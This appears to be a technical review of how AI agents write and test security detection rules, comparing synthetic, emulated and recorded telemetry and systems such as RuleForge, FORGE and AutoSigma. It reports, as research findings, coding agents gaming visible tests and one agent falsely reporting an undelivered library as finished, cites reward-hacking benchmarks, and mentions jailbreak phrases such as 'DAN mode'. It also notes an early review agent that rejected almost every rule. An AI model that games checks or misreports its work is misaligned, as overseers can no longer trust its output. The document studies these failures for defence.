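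An agent's test runs also ended in an error about as often on issues it solved (19.8% of runs on average) as on issues it failed to solve (21.3%), and the difference is not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence about the tests, because an error can come from a broken setup and agents run many tests before a program is finished. But it doesn't support the idea that an agent's own test results show whether its final answer is correct.

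### Building to the visible check

An agent that makes the same mistake in its code and its tests is working towards the right goal with wrong information. Tests can also mislead when an agent works to pass them and neglects the rest of the job. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied this in 18 runs of GitHub's Copilot agent, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5.

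The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table for web pages, reproducing the behaviour of a React version in Angular. Both are frameworks for building web interfaces. The agents had to deliver the table as a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can call. The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser. A library does nothing on a page until a program uses it, so the tests ran against a small demo application that was supposed to call the library.

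In six runs the agents had no access to these tests, and they delivered real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222. The agents had written their own unit tests, but these did not cover the interactive behaviour where the gaps were. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the 222 tests as they worked, but they saw only the test names and results, not the code. In six of these runs, the instructions told them to treat the tests as an aid, not the goal. Eleven of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The remaining agent never ran the tests, and its library scored 161.

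Despite the high scores, the demo in seven of the 12 runs performed some of the required functions itself, and the corresponding parts of the library were unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a Claude Opus 4.7 run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed after the same change. Another GPT-5.5 run delivered a single application file of 1,758 lines and no library, although the agent's closing message listed the library's parts as finished.

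Ma and colleagues do not regard this as cheating, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed all of them. However, the tests did not check whether the library was in use. They were independent of the agent because the researchers had written them. Independence protects against shared mistakes, but independent tests can still be incomplete, and an agent that can run them repeatedly may leave out whatever they do not cover.

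A detection agent could do something similar with real attack data. Suppose a team tells it to write a rule that fires on a recorded `forfiles` attack and allows it unlimited attempts. A rule that matches the specific file name in the recording would pass, but it would miss an intruder who uses a different name. This could happen even if the recording is accurate and the agent has understood the task correctly.

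Deliberate cheating is a separate problem, and its frequency varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It gives a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same benchmark. Instructions can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Neither the benchmark nor Vaid's study covered work on detection rules.

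### How far detection rules resemble programs

A coding agent and a detection agent can go wrong in the same way. Each agent uses the same assumptions to write its code or rules and the tests for them, and the test oracle is weak because it relies on the agent's own belief about the right answer.

The coding study's terms apply to the broken `forfiles` rule. Its synthetic test event had the bare name `forfiles.exe` where a real log has a full path. The event triggers the fault, because the broken rule fires on it and a correct rule does not. But the test passes when the rule fires, so it misses the fault. The event also satisfies every part of the rule's condition, which is something like complete line coverage.

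A programming task usually has a specification that states what the program must do. In the benchmarks that Konstantinou and colleagues used, the task description served as the specification and the reference program supplied the correct outputs. A threat report is a weaker guide for writing detection rules because it records what one group of intruders did on one occasion. The next group chooses its own procedure and has good reason to choose one that existing rules miss.

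A tester who reads a report without seeing the rule can correct the rule author's misreadings of it, but can't supply what the report leaves out. Suppose the report mentions only that intruders used `at` to schedule script files. The tester will write accurate events that contain `at -f`. A rule that matches only `at -f` will pass, although it misses every intruder who pipes a command to `at`.

In coding, tests written without seeing the faulty code kept their advantage even when the task description was brief or vague. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on MBPP with three deliberately weakened versions of each description. Tests from these versions still detected between 10.6 and 14.0 percentage points more faults, on average, than tests from the full description plus the faulty code. This is mildly encouraging for testing a rule from a short threat report. However,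 a model can often reconstruct an introductory programming exercise from general knowledge, which won't tell it which field a particular company's devices use for command lines.

The test inputs also differ. If a program must accept any list of numbers, any list of numbers is a fair test. A synthetic event, however, rests on an assumption about what a machine writes in its log, and that assumption may be false. If the event could never occur in real telemetry, the team learns nothing about catching attacks from whether the rule alerts on it. In the coding study, the models seemed to choose useful inputs and make mistakes mainly in the expected values. With detection rules they can get both wrong, so the coding results may understate the problem.

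Tests of harmless behaviour are also harder to write for detection rules than for ordinary code. Liang and colleagues give the example of a sorting function, where a test can overlook a forbidden side effect or reject a permitted result by insisting on one order for items that count as equal. A programmer can check the requirement to see which side effects and orderings are allowed. No equivalent document describes all the normal activity on a network, so a separate tester who has only the threat report is no better able than the rule's author to write good benign tests.

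The coding result most likely to apply to detection rules is that a tester who sees the code relies on it too heavily. The effect appeared in all five models, and its likely cause isn't specific to Python. A model's output depends on the text it is given, which would include the faulty rule. The problem may be even worse for rules than for programs, because a short rule's condition almost describes an event that will match it, whereas a tester of code must still work out what the program should return.

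Two related results probably also apply to detection rules. If an agent writes a description from a finished rule, tests based on that description are not independent of the rule, even if another session writes them from the description alone. Having many tests, or tests that exercise every part of a condition, is poor evidence that the expected results are right.

The sizes of the effects are only suggestive. The detection rates of 14% and 25% depend on the models, the tasks and the choice of hard faults. For detection rules, the gain from hiding the rule could be larger, because so much about the test events can be inferred from the rule, or smaller, because the threat report omits so much. The 18 runs on one programming task show that agents sometimes tailor their code to a visible check, but they are weak evidence of how often detection agents would do so.

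Chen and colleagues' result is the least safe to apply to detection rules, because their agents worked on established projects that already had tests written by human programmers. A new detection rule often has only the tests that the agent writes. Even a circular test can check brackets, operators and field names, so telling the agent to skip tests could remove the only check on them.

Researchers could run a direct experiment on detection rules. They could collect faulty agent-written rules, then have the same model write one set of tests with the rule in view and another from the threat report alone. They would also need a counterpart to the reference program. The recorded attacks and matching patterns in the benchmark by Chakraborty and colleagues could supply part of it, since they identify true attack events without relying on the agent's rule.

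## What a pass shows on synthetic, emulated and recorded telemetry

An invented event may not match what a real machine logs, so how much a pass shows depends largely on how much of the test the rule's author controls.

### Six sources of test input

The list below starts with the source over which the author has the most control:

1. Synthetic event in the final log format: the agent writes every field and value that the rule will read.
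2. Synthetic raw log: the agent writes the original log text, and the platform's real parser (the software that splits the text into named fields) does the rest.
3. Emulation the agent chose: the agent picks a command and runs it on a real system, which writes the log.
4. Emulation someone else chose: another person or agent picks the command.
5. Recorded attack: someone else chose the actions, and the log already exists.
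6. Production logs: nobody arranged the events for the test.

The `forfiles` rule can illustrate five faults that a test might expose. The rule has the wrong field format if it expects `forfiles.exe` where the log holds a full path. It has a parser mismatch if it looks for a field named `Image` but the platform's parser stores that value under another name. It describes the wrong procedure if it expects `forfiles` to start PowerShell when the attackers used it to start Python. It misses a variant if it covers `/c` but not `-c`. It is too broad if it raises an alert whenever an administrator deletes old logs.

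The table shows whether each source can expose a fault that the agent does not know about:

| Test input | Wrong field format | Parser mismatch | Wrong procedure | Missed variant | Rule too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic event, final format | No | No | No | No | No |
| Synthetic raw log | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Emulation the agent chose | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
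| Emulation someone else chose | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Recorded attack | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Production logs | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |

These entries come from reasoning about how each kind of event arises. No published study appears to have run one set of rules against all six sources.

Several entries depend on details of the test. An agent that runs the wrong procedure may notice only if the command fails. Another tester can correct a misreading of the threat report, unless that tester has misread it too. A recorded attack exposes a parser mismatch only if the team kept the raw logs and sends them through the current parser. Laboratory machines and recordings may reveal that a rule is too broad, because they contain some harmless activity, though usually much less than a working network does.

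Giving the rule's author less control over the test data does not always make the test better. The author has no influence over production logs, and they are the best source for finding false alerts. But they rarely contain a known attack, so they are nearly useless for finding attacks the rule misses.

### The `forfiles` rule on a real machine

The original rule expects the bare name in `Image`, so it passes on a synthetic event that has the bare name there. It also passes if the agent writes the bare name into a raw log, because a parser would normally copy the name unchanged.

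When the agent runs `forfiles` on a real Windows machine, the log contains `C:\Windows\System32\forfiles.exe` and the rule does not fire. This failure is easier to repair correctly than a failure on an invented event because Windows wrote the logged event, so the rule has to change.

Suppose the agent corrects the path and runs the same command again. The rule now fires, which is good evidence that it reads the right field in the right format. But the agent used `/c` because it knows no other spelling, so the run cannot show that the rule misses `-c`. Another tester who typed `-c` would expose the omission. A recorded attack would expose it only if the intruder had used `-c`. A month of production logs would probably contain no attack through `forfiles`, but it would show how many clean-up jobs trigger the rule.

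A rule can also pass an emulated test for the wrong reason. Emulation tools leave their own traces, such as the script that launches each command. A rule that matches one of these traces will fire in the laboratory but miss a real intruder, so the tester should check which event caused the alert.

### Microsoft's comparison of synthetic and real logs

In May 2026, Microsoft published a study of how closely AI-written attack logs resemble real ones. Microsoft gave the models the name of an ATT&CK technique and a short description of the attacker's action, and asked them to write log entries with fields such as the process name, the parent process (the program that started it) and the command line.

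Microsoft tried three methods of generating logs. In the simplest, a model built up the logs over several turns, following a series of expert-written prompts. Another used three agents in a loop, with one writing the logs, one criticising them and one suggesting improvements.

The remaining method was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. A judge model compared each synthetic log with a real one, gave partial credit for the right meaning and deducted points if the text was not identical. This method needs many real logs. Microsoft expanded hundreds of training examples into thousands by rewording the attack descriptions and changing details such as program names.

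The real logs came from three datasets:

- Microsoft's own threat researchers supplied ten runs of repeatable attack simulations, each built around a specific security goal, such as detecting the theft of credentials from Windows servers.
- The Security Datasets Project is an open collection of malicious and harmless logs from several platforms.
- ATLASv2 contains logs from ten multi-stage attacks on two Windows virtual machines, of which Microsoft used only the malicious activity.

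Microsoft scored the prompts and the agent loop by recall, the share of expected log entries that the model generated. The agent loop did much better than the prompts on all three datasets, and it worked best with reasoning models. Reinforcement learning looked promising, but Microsoft concluded that it would need a lot of labelled data.

A model could score well on this measure and still write logs unsuitable for testing an exact-match rule. The judge compared process names, parent process names and the meaning of the command lines, and it accepted a bare program name in place of a full path. Every synthetic log in a set could therefore contain the path error from the example rule and still count as correct. Surplus entries also don't affect recall, so a model can invent events that the attack would not produce without lowering its score. The published results do not include a test of any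 detection rule on the synthetic logs.

Microsoft acknowledges part of this problem. The agents' logs often had events in the right order and the right parent processes. But they differed noticeably from real logs in process paths, command-line arguments and service names, and Microsoft says this limits their use for testing how well detections work. Rules like the one for `forfiles` match on these details.

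### A perfect score that hid a complete miss

*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring what a synthetic pass can hide. Maiorano attacked two deliberately vulnerable applications, a chatbot and a website, and software turned each successful attack into a Sigma rule using fixed templates rather than an agent. As a basic check, Maiorano built a log line from the first keyword of each rule. All 15 rules that this method could evaluate fired, a result Maiorano calls self-referential.

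The chatbot rules for prompt attacks then caught none of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection that Maiorano had not used to write them. The rules matched stock phrases such as "DAN mode", which people use to bypass a model's restrictions, but the AdvBench requests were in plain prose. The rules in effect missed a whole variant of the attack, and testing them on log lines made from their own keywords could not have exposed this.

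Maiorano revised the rules by adding words and patterns typical of harmful requests. The revised rules matched 30 of the 50 requests in a simple Python test program, but only 15 when Maiorano loaded the same requests into OpenSearch, a real search platform for logs.

Maiorano gives two reasons for the drop. OpenSearch did not accept a word-boundary symbol, so Maiorano had to remove it from the converted rules. Matching on the relevant field was also case-sensitive in OpenSearch but not in the Python program.

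The change affected the website rules even more. As a group, they had scored 100% on lines built from their own keywords, but in OpenSearch they matched nothing. They raised no false alerts on 50 harmless web requests, but Maiorano warns that this was only because they detected nothing.

The detection rates may not apply to other rules, since chatbot requests are quite different from process logs. The 30 matches also overstate how well the revised rules work, because Maiorano wrote those rules after seeing the first version fail on AdvBench. On HarmBench, another public collection, the revised rules matched only 7 of 50 requests in OpenSearch.

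The drop from 30 to 15 is more instructive because the requests stayed the same and only the software that ran the rules changed. A synthetic event tests more if it goes through the platform that will run the rule in production, as it does in systems such as Google's event simulation.

### When the agent chooses the emulation

*Building Scalable Detection-as-Code Pipelines with Agentic Validation and Refinement* (Opel, 2025), a paper for the security training organisation SANS, proposes a pipeline that uses emulated attacks instead of invented events. Language models convert the detection logic, analyse variants of the attack and run simulations from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small scripted attacks. The pipeline then queries the log platform Splunk to measure true positives and false negatives.

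This removes one source of shared mistakes. People outside the pipeline wrote the attack scripts, and real software produces the telemetry, so a model cannot put an invented path into the test. But models still do the variant analysis. If their analysis misses that `forfiles` accepts `-c`, that variant is unlikely to be simulated, and an attack that is not simulated cannot count as a false negative. The measured recall therefore covers only the variants that the pipeline includes. True positives and false negatives also don't measure false alerts, so a rule that fires on every new process could score perfectly on both.

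*Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ARMS, a related system that takes an existing Sigma rule and writes new rules for other techniques an attacker might switch to. For each technique, ARMS finds the Atomic Red Team test whose description is closest to the original rule and puts that test's command into the model's prompt.

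To check the new rules, the researchers attacked a Windows 10 machine with Caldera, MITRE's automated emulation tool, and then scanned its logs. They tried ARMS with three language models. For each model, between 49 and 55 rules applied to this machine, and at least 94.1% of them detected the attack. A general-purpose model without ARMS produced 15 applicable rules, of which 86.7% worked.

These results are good evidence that most of the rules can match events in real Windows telemetry, but weaker evidence that they catch variants of the tested commands. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues do not describe any step to ensure that Caldera's commands differed from those in the prompts. If the commands were the same, the model had already seen each test command when it wrote the rule, and a pass shows only that the rule catches that command.

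ARMS looks for alternatives to the original technique, but for each alternative it selects only the test closest to the original rule. It may therefore skip the procedures that differ most from what the rule's author had in mind.

The test machine also recorded more than an ordinary computer might, because the researchers had installed Sysmon and turned on logging of the full text of PowerShell commands. A rule that depends on such logs can pass in the laboratory but produce no alerts on office machines that do not keep them. To find this fault, a team has to check which logs its own machines produce.

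Agents that plan longer emulations also omit techniques. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) tested language models that turn threat reports into attack plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans for five reports covered 41% to 70% of the techniques in each report. Of the techniques in each plan, 67% to 95% also appeared in the report, so omissions were more common than additions.

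The real coverage was probably somewhat higher, because in one plan the researchers examined closely, some of the missing techniques took place as part of other steps. Newer models may also omit fewer techniques. But if an agent both plans the emulation and writes the rules, any technique it overlooks may have neither a test nor a rule, and the results would then show no failure.

### Testing on the attack that produced the rule

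An agent can avoid many format errors by running the attack before it writes the rule. Magonia advises teams to carry out the behaviour in a safe environment and build the rule from the output, so that the rule starts from real fields and values. That output is then a weak test of the rule, because a rule built to match an event will normally match it.

A demonstration in Elastic's *Supercharge Your SOC* may have this problem. It concerns a real attack in which intruders delivered a backdoor through the infrastructure of the text editor Notepad++. Elastic's system already held evidence of the attack when the user asked a coding agent for a rule to detect activity similar to what was in the system, involving `notepad++.exe` and `BluetoothService.exe`.

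The agent traced which processes started which and extracted signs of the attack. It wrote two rules, one for suspicious programs started by Notepad++ and one for the disguised `BluetoothService.exe`. It immediately ran them on "threat emulation data" and found several hits.

Elastic does not say whether this was the data the agent had just examined. If it was, hits were almost guaranteed. They would confirm that the rules use valid fields and values, but would provide no evidence that the rules catch an intruder who picks a different file name. Elastic also gives no figures for missed attacks or false alerts.

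Recorded telemetry is more informative when someone other than the agent decides which events count as attacks. The CTI-REALM benchmark, the source of the `at` example, works this way for Linux machines and, according to Microsoft, for two kinds of Microsoft cloud system. Its agents can search the telemetry while they work, so hiding it from them would make the test stricter.

### The case for synthetic events

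Emulation is not always practical. Emulating the APT41 attack on Citrix devices requires a Citrix device. Few teams want to run destructive malware, even in a laboratory. Recordings exist only for attacks that someone has already observed or emulated.

Creating a synthetic event requires no vulnerable machine and does no damage, and an agent can write one soon after reading about a new attack. Teams can also share synthetic events without exposing customers' data. Microsoft recommends them for early design and testing and for widening coverage, but notes that they do not replace all laboratory work.

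Synthetic data can also cover a range of cases systematically. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a framework in which a language-model agent generates the initial training data for an attack detector. Its main example is the reverse shell, in which a compromised machine connects to the attacker's computer and accepts its commands. A security analyst, with or without an agent's help, writes a plan that includes a taxonomy of cases, and the software then generates examples one by one.

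That detector is a trained model rather than a rule, but a team could use the same approach to write a test for each known way of opening a reverse shell, whereas a single recorded attack might contain only one. But the taxonomy includes only the methods its author knows, so the tests are more independent if someone other than the rule's author writes it.

A pass on a synthetic event is evidence that the rule will match a similar event if an attack produces one. If the synthetic event went through the real platform, this evidence also covers the parts of the platform that handled it. The pass does not show that the attack produces such an event.

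One emulation can supply much of the missing evidence. A team could run `forfiles` once on a test machine and keep the event as a template. An agent could then change only the parts an intruder controls, for example by replacing `/c` with `-c` or naming a different program for `forfiles` to start, and leave the path in `Image` as Windows wrote it. The agent could quickly generate dozens of tests this way without reintroducing the bare name, but it would still miss any variant it did not know about.

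## Separating the agent that writes from the agent that tests

An agent that knows only the spelling `/c` will leave `-c` out of both its rule and its tests, but a different tester might include it. Teams can separate rule writing from testing in several ways, from opening a new session with the same model to using attack data from another company. With the easier methods, the rule and its tests still share more of their origin.

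The builders of three systems that write detection rules have described how separate models review the output, but none of them compared an agent's own tests with independent ones. The evidence on how often two models make the same mistake comes from other tasks, such as programming and multiple-choice questions.

### Four degrees of separation

The smallest step is a fresh session, in which the same model starts with an empty conversation. This removes the author's earlier reasoning and abandoned drafts, but not anything the team copies into the new session. In the coding experiments, a fresh session helped only when the model could no longer see the faulty program. Both sessions also rely on the same general knowledge, so if the model treats `Image` as a bare program name in the first, it will probably do so in the second.

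Giving the testing agent a different role and prompt changes what the model looks for. The writing agent tries to finish a rule, while the testing agent can be told to list every way of running a command through `forfiles`. That list may include `-c` if the model knows about it but had no reason to think of it while writing the rule. A new prompt won't help if the model lacks that knowledge.

A model from a different family (a group of models that one company develops from a common base) was trained differently, so it may produce the right format where the writing agent's model does not. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, so models from several families can repeat the same misconception. Both models also still work from the same threat report.

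Tests gain the most independence when they come from a different organisation or data source. Another company may have seen the attack and kept the logs, so tests built from them don't depend on the report or the model that the rule writer used. Real telemetry also removes the need to rely on the tester's beliefs about what machines record in their logs. Some overlap can remain, because many teams emulate attacks with the same public scripts.

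| Separation | What it removes | What author and tester still share | Does it expose the bare `forfiles.exe`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Earlier reasoning and drafts | Model, report, any copied notes | Only if the mistake arose in the earlier conversation |
| Different role and prompt | The aim of finishing the rule | Model, report | Sometimes, if the model knows the right format |
| Different model family | Mistakes peculiar to one family | Report, public sources | Sometimes, if the other model knows better |
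| Different organisation or data source | The report and local notes | Some public sources and scripts | Yes, if the events are real telemetry |

These entries are based on reasoning, since no published study appears to have tried all four steps on the same rules. A team need not take the steps in order. For the path mistake, the same model that wrote the rule, given a recorded `forfiles` attack, is a better tester than another company's model that invents an event.

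### An information barrier

Whichever tester a team chooses, the result depends on what passes between tester and author. An information barrier sets this out in advance:

| Material | Author | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Threat report | Sees it | Sees it |
| Log schema, with real sample events | Sees it | Sees it |
| Detection rule | Writes it | Never sees it |
| Test events and expected results | Never sees them | Writes or chooses them |
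| Verdict | Sees pass or fail | Does not need it |

The tester first writes the events and the expected results. An ordinary program then runs the rule over the events on the real log platform and returns the verdict to the author.

If the testing agent cannot see the rule, it cannot write a circular test from it. Hiding the test events from the agent that writes the rule also prevents that agent from copying a made-up account name into the rule or building the condition around one file name.

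The log schema lists the fields in each log source and what they hold. If it listed only field names, the author and the tester could both assume that `Image` holds a bare program name. One real event from any Windows program would show them that it holds a full path.

A verdict still gives the author some information, and some of the coding agents that Ma and colleagues studied tailored their work to tests whose code they never saw. The author learns less if it gets only one verdict per attempt, covering the whole test set, and has a limited number of attempts. The same concern applies to the design of held-out data.

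A failed test does not show whether the rule or the event is wrong. A person who can see both should decide which is wrong before the author changes anything, preferably by running the attack on a test machine.

The barrier does nothing about mistakes or omissions in the threat report, since author and tester both rely on it.

### RuleForge: ten invented requests, a judge and real traffic

*RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon Web Services uses to write detection rules for web attacks. Each rule is meant to detect web requests that exploit one published software vulnerability. The system works from Nuclei templates, which are structured descriptions written for an open-source vulnerability scanner and include examples of malicious requests.

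One of its rules covers a flaw in an add-on for the project-tracking software Jira. The flaw lets attackers read files on the server by putting `../../` in a request, which moves up through the folders. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
path          equals    "/plugins/servlet/snjFooterNavigationConfig"
query_string  contains  "../../"
```

For each vulnerability, RuleForge drafts five candidate rules in parallel and can revise each up to five times. A candidate must pass several checks, ending with review by a security engineer.

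The opening gate consists of synthetic tests. A model writes seven malicious requests and three benign ones, based on the examples in the template, and the rule must classify at least eight of the ten correctly. Garg and colleagues allow two errors because the model sometimes labels its own requests wrongly. The allowance has odd effects:

| Behaviour of the rule | Malicious requests correct | Benign requests correct | Total | Result |
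|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every request | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 7 | Fail |
| Flags all malicious and two benign requests | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 8 | Pass |
| Misses two malicious requests, flags no benign ones | 5 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 8 | Pass |
| Never fires | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 3 | Fail |

A rule that flags two of the three benign requests can therefore pass, even though it gets only one more answer right than a rule that flags everything. Yet Garg and colleagues prioritize avoiding false positives, because they would mark ordinary users as attackers. They also acknowledge that the vulnerability descriptions contain no benign requests that resemble the attack, so the tests do not cover these hard cases.

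The next gate is a judge, a model that reads the vulnerability description and the rule, then estimates the probability that the rule misses some of the malicious requests described and the probability that it targets something that merely tends to accompany the attack. Subtracting each from 1 gives a sensitivity score, which must reach 0.5, and a specificity score, which must reach 0.7. If either score is too low, the judge's reasons go back to the author for the next revision.

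The surviving rules then run on a random sample of production traffic, up to five billion records a month. To pass, a rule must match between 10 and 500 internet addresses, and Amazon's threat intelligence must label more than 70% of them as malicious. This is the first gate that uses real events instead of ones made up by the rule's author or another model. It also rejects rules that never fire, but it applies only to rules that do not inspect the body of a request.

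#### What the judge added

Garg and colleagues checked the judge on 100 generated rules, treating the traffic gate's result as the right answer. They multiplied the judge's two scores into one, which had an AUROC of 0.75. This means that a randomly chosen good rule would score higher than a randomly chosen bad one about three times in four, compared with half the time by guessing. The judge is therefore useful for deciding which rules to check further, but not reliable enough to approve rules by itself.

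The judge did better when Garg and colleagues asked about problems with a rule than when they asked whether the rule was correct. Questions based on what human reviewers look for also worked better than general questions about false positives and false negatives. The author's ratings of its own confidence while writing rules always fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and did little to separate good rules from bad.

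In the main comparison, the system generated rules for fifty vulnerabilities twice. In one run, it accepted or rejected rules on the synthetic tests alone and sent the author only the number of tests each rule had passed. In the other, it also used the judge's scores and sent the judge's reasons to the author. Both runs produced the same number of good rules, but the run with the judge had 67% fewer false positives and 71% fewer rules that matched no addresses.

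This is direct evidence that a check beyond the synthetic tests can remove many bad rules. The size of the effect is less clear because the paper gives percentages without counts, so a fall of 67% could mean a drop from three rules to one. The judge also both blocked weak rules and explained their faults to the author, and the explanations might have helped even without the blocking.

The comparison does not test separation between models either, because the author and judge both come from the Claude family. Garg and colleagues warn that the judge may favour rules from its own family, and suggest using another model family in future work. Comparing judges from the same family and from different families would show whether the judge's family affects its judgements.

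The definition of a correct rule is also indirect. The reputation of an address shows who probably sent a request, but not whether the request exploited the vulnerability. If a rule for the Jira flaw lost its first condition, it would flag any request with `../../`. Many of the matches would come from known attackers scanning for other flaws, so the rule could look precise, although it might still fail by exceeding the limit of 500 addresses. A correct rule for a rare attack could also fail because fewer than ten addresses had tried the attack.

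Garg and colleagues also compared the judge's reasoning with that of human experts on nine rules. The judge and the experts agreed on six. On the other three, the judge was overconfident and missed weaknesses that the experts found. Garg and colleagues say that nine rules are too few for a firm conclusion, but all three disagreements were of the kind that lets a bad rule through.

In the run without the judge, the author saw only a score, much as it would behind an information barrier. The poorer results of that run suggest that a score alone does little to help an author repair a rule. A team could hide the test events from the author and still let a separate judge explain what looks wrong with the rule, as long as the judge has not seen the events either.

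### Reviewers in FORGE and AutoSigma

FORGE, Mitiga's rule-writing system, has more reviewers than RuleForge. Many agents each draft one candidate rule, and the system discards duplicates. Two reviewers, one using a larger model and one a faster model, then check each remaining candidate against the company's written rulebook. Next, a "red team" agent lists harmless activity that would trigger the rule. Rules that pass these reviews must fire on real customer telemetry from several environments without producing too many alerts, and a person makes the final decision. According to Mitiga, more than 1,000 rules have come through this process in several months.

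Mitiga's first red-team agent rejected almost every rule. Nearly every useful rule carries some risk of false alerts and leaves an attacker some way around it, so an agent told to find faults can almost always find one. Mitiga rebuilt the agent to estimate how serious the risk is and suggest a specific improvement. It now passes most rules to the human reviewer with a warning and rejects only the hopeless ones.

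Mitiga's experience is compatible with Amazon's finding that a judge does better when asked to look for flaws. RuleForge asks how likely a flaw is and sets a threshold, whereas Mitiga's original agent apparently rejected a rule for any flaw. A high rejection rate doesn't show that a reviewer is good, because a reviewer could catch every faulty rule by rejecting all rules.

Other failures in FORGE had little to do with security. Some good rules were lost because a model reviewer gave its verdict in a conversational paragraph that the next program could not parse. The reviewers also passed some bad rules that failed to load when Mitiga tried to run them. Mitiga added a simple program that loads each rule before the resource-intensive checks begin, which catches faults that the reviewers had missed.

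The check on customer telemetry has the same limits as any test on production logs. A rule may fire on harmless activity, and a correct rule may not fire because no customer has experienced the attack it detects. Mitiga intends to carry out each attack safely and check that the rule fires, but this was still a plan in August 2026.

AutoSigma, which Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues describe in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, the paper with the APT41 report, has the least separation of the three. One agent writes a Sigma rule from a description of an attack step and similar existing rules. A validator agent reads the draft and checks whether it describes the attack, makes logical sense and has the right format. The validator sends comments back to the writing agent for up to five rounds. Both agents can use the same underlying model.

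Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues ran AutoSigma with and without the validator on five reports about APT41. With an OpenAI model, 81% to 93% of the rules from each report were valid without the validator, and all were valid with it. With a small local model, the average share of valid rules across reports on three hacking groups rose from 47.5% to 71.7% with the validator.

Validity mainly means that a standard tool can convert the rule into a query for a log platform. According to one passage, a valid rule should also detect at least one relevant malicious event, but the results do not report this separately. The results are good evidence that a second reading corrects faulty syntax, but weak evidence that it corrects a misunderstanding of the attack. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues say that the validator is not meant to deal with hallucinations, the false details that models invent.

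### Reading a rule and running it

The three systems combine two kinds of check:

| System | Who reads the rule | What runs the rule automatically |
|---|---|---|
| RuleForge | One judge from the author's model family | Ten synthetic requests, then production traffic |
| FORGE | Two reviewers and a red-team agent | Customer telemetry |
| AutoSigma | One validator, possibly the author's own model | Nothing during the revision loop |

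A reviewer that reads a rule predicts how it will behave, while a test that runs the rule shows how it behaves on particular events. Reading does not require an event, so a reviewer can notice that a condition covers `/c` but not `-c` even if nobody has recorded an attack with either. A reviewer can also identify which part of the rule is wrong. In one case, RuleForge's judge and a human expert both flagged a pattern for database attacks as too loose, and the judge quoted the part at fault.

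However, the accuracy of a prediction depends on the reviewer's knowledge of the logs and the platform. A model that treats `Image` as a bare name will approve the broken `forfiles` rule. Maiorano's rules matched half as many requests on a real log platform as in a Python program, and a reviewer could have predicted this only by knowing how the platform handled the relevant field.

An information barrier cannot protect a reviewer the way it protects a tester, because a reviewer has to see the rule. Nobody appears to have measured whether a faulty rule biases the models that review it, as faulty code biased the models that tested it. As a precaution, the reviewing model could list the variants and harmless look-alikes it expects before it sees the rule.

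Reading a rule also takes little computing. Amazon uses its judge to filter rules before the production-traffic check, which takes far more. When Garg and colleagues raised the score a rule needed from the judge, far fewer rules failed the traffic check, and most of the rules that would have passed it remained. A judge that is right three times in four is useful here because a later check can catch many of its mistakes.

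### Programs that failed together

Long before language models, engineers had reason to doubt that separate authors make independent mistakes. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The system runs every version and accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input.

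In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor.

The precautions resembled an information barrier. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. They sent their questions by email so that nobody picked up extra hints in conversation. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program.

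Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with a carefully checked reference version. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

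About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. In one case, programmers had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Some checked whether the angle at the middle point was 180 degrees but forgot that the points can also form an angle of zero. People tend to go wrong at this point in the problem; nobody had copied the mistake, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification.

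Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper cautioned that the experiment covered one small program, and concluded that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and the same specification. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. In a run of a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

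Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. The task required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in every language and in programs from several companies' agents.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group failed on 419. Voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program made, but it could not correct a mistake that two of the three shared.

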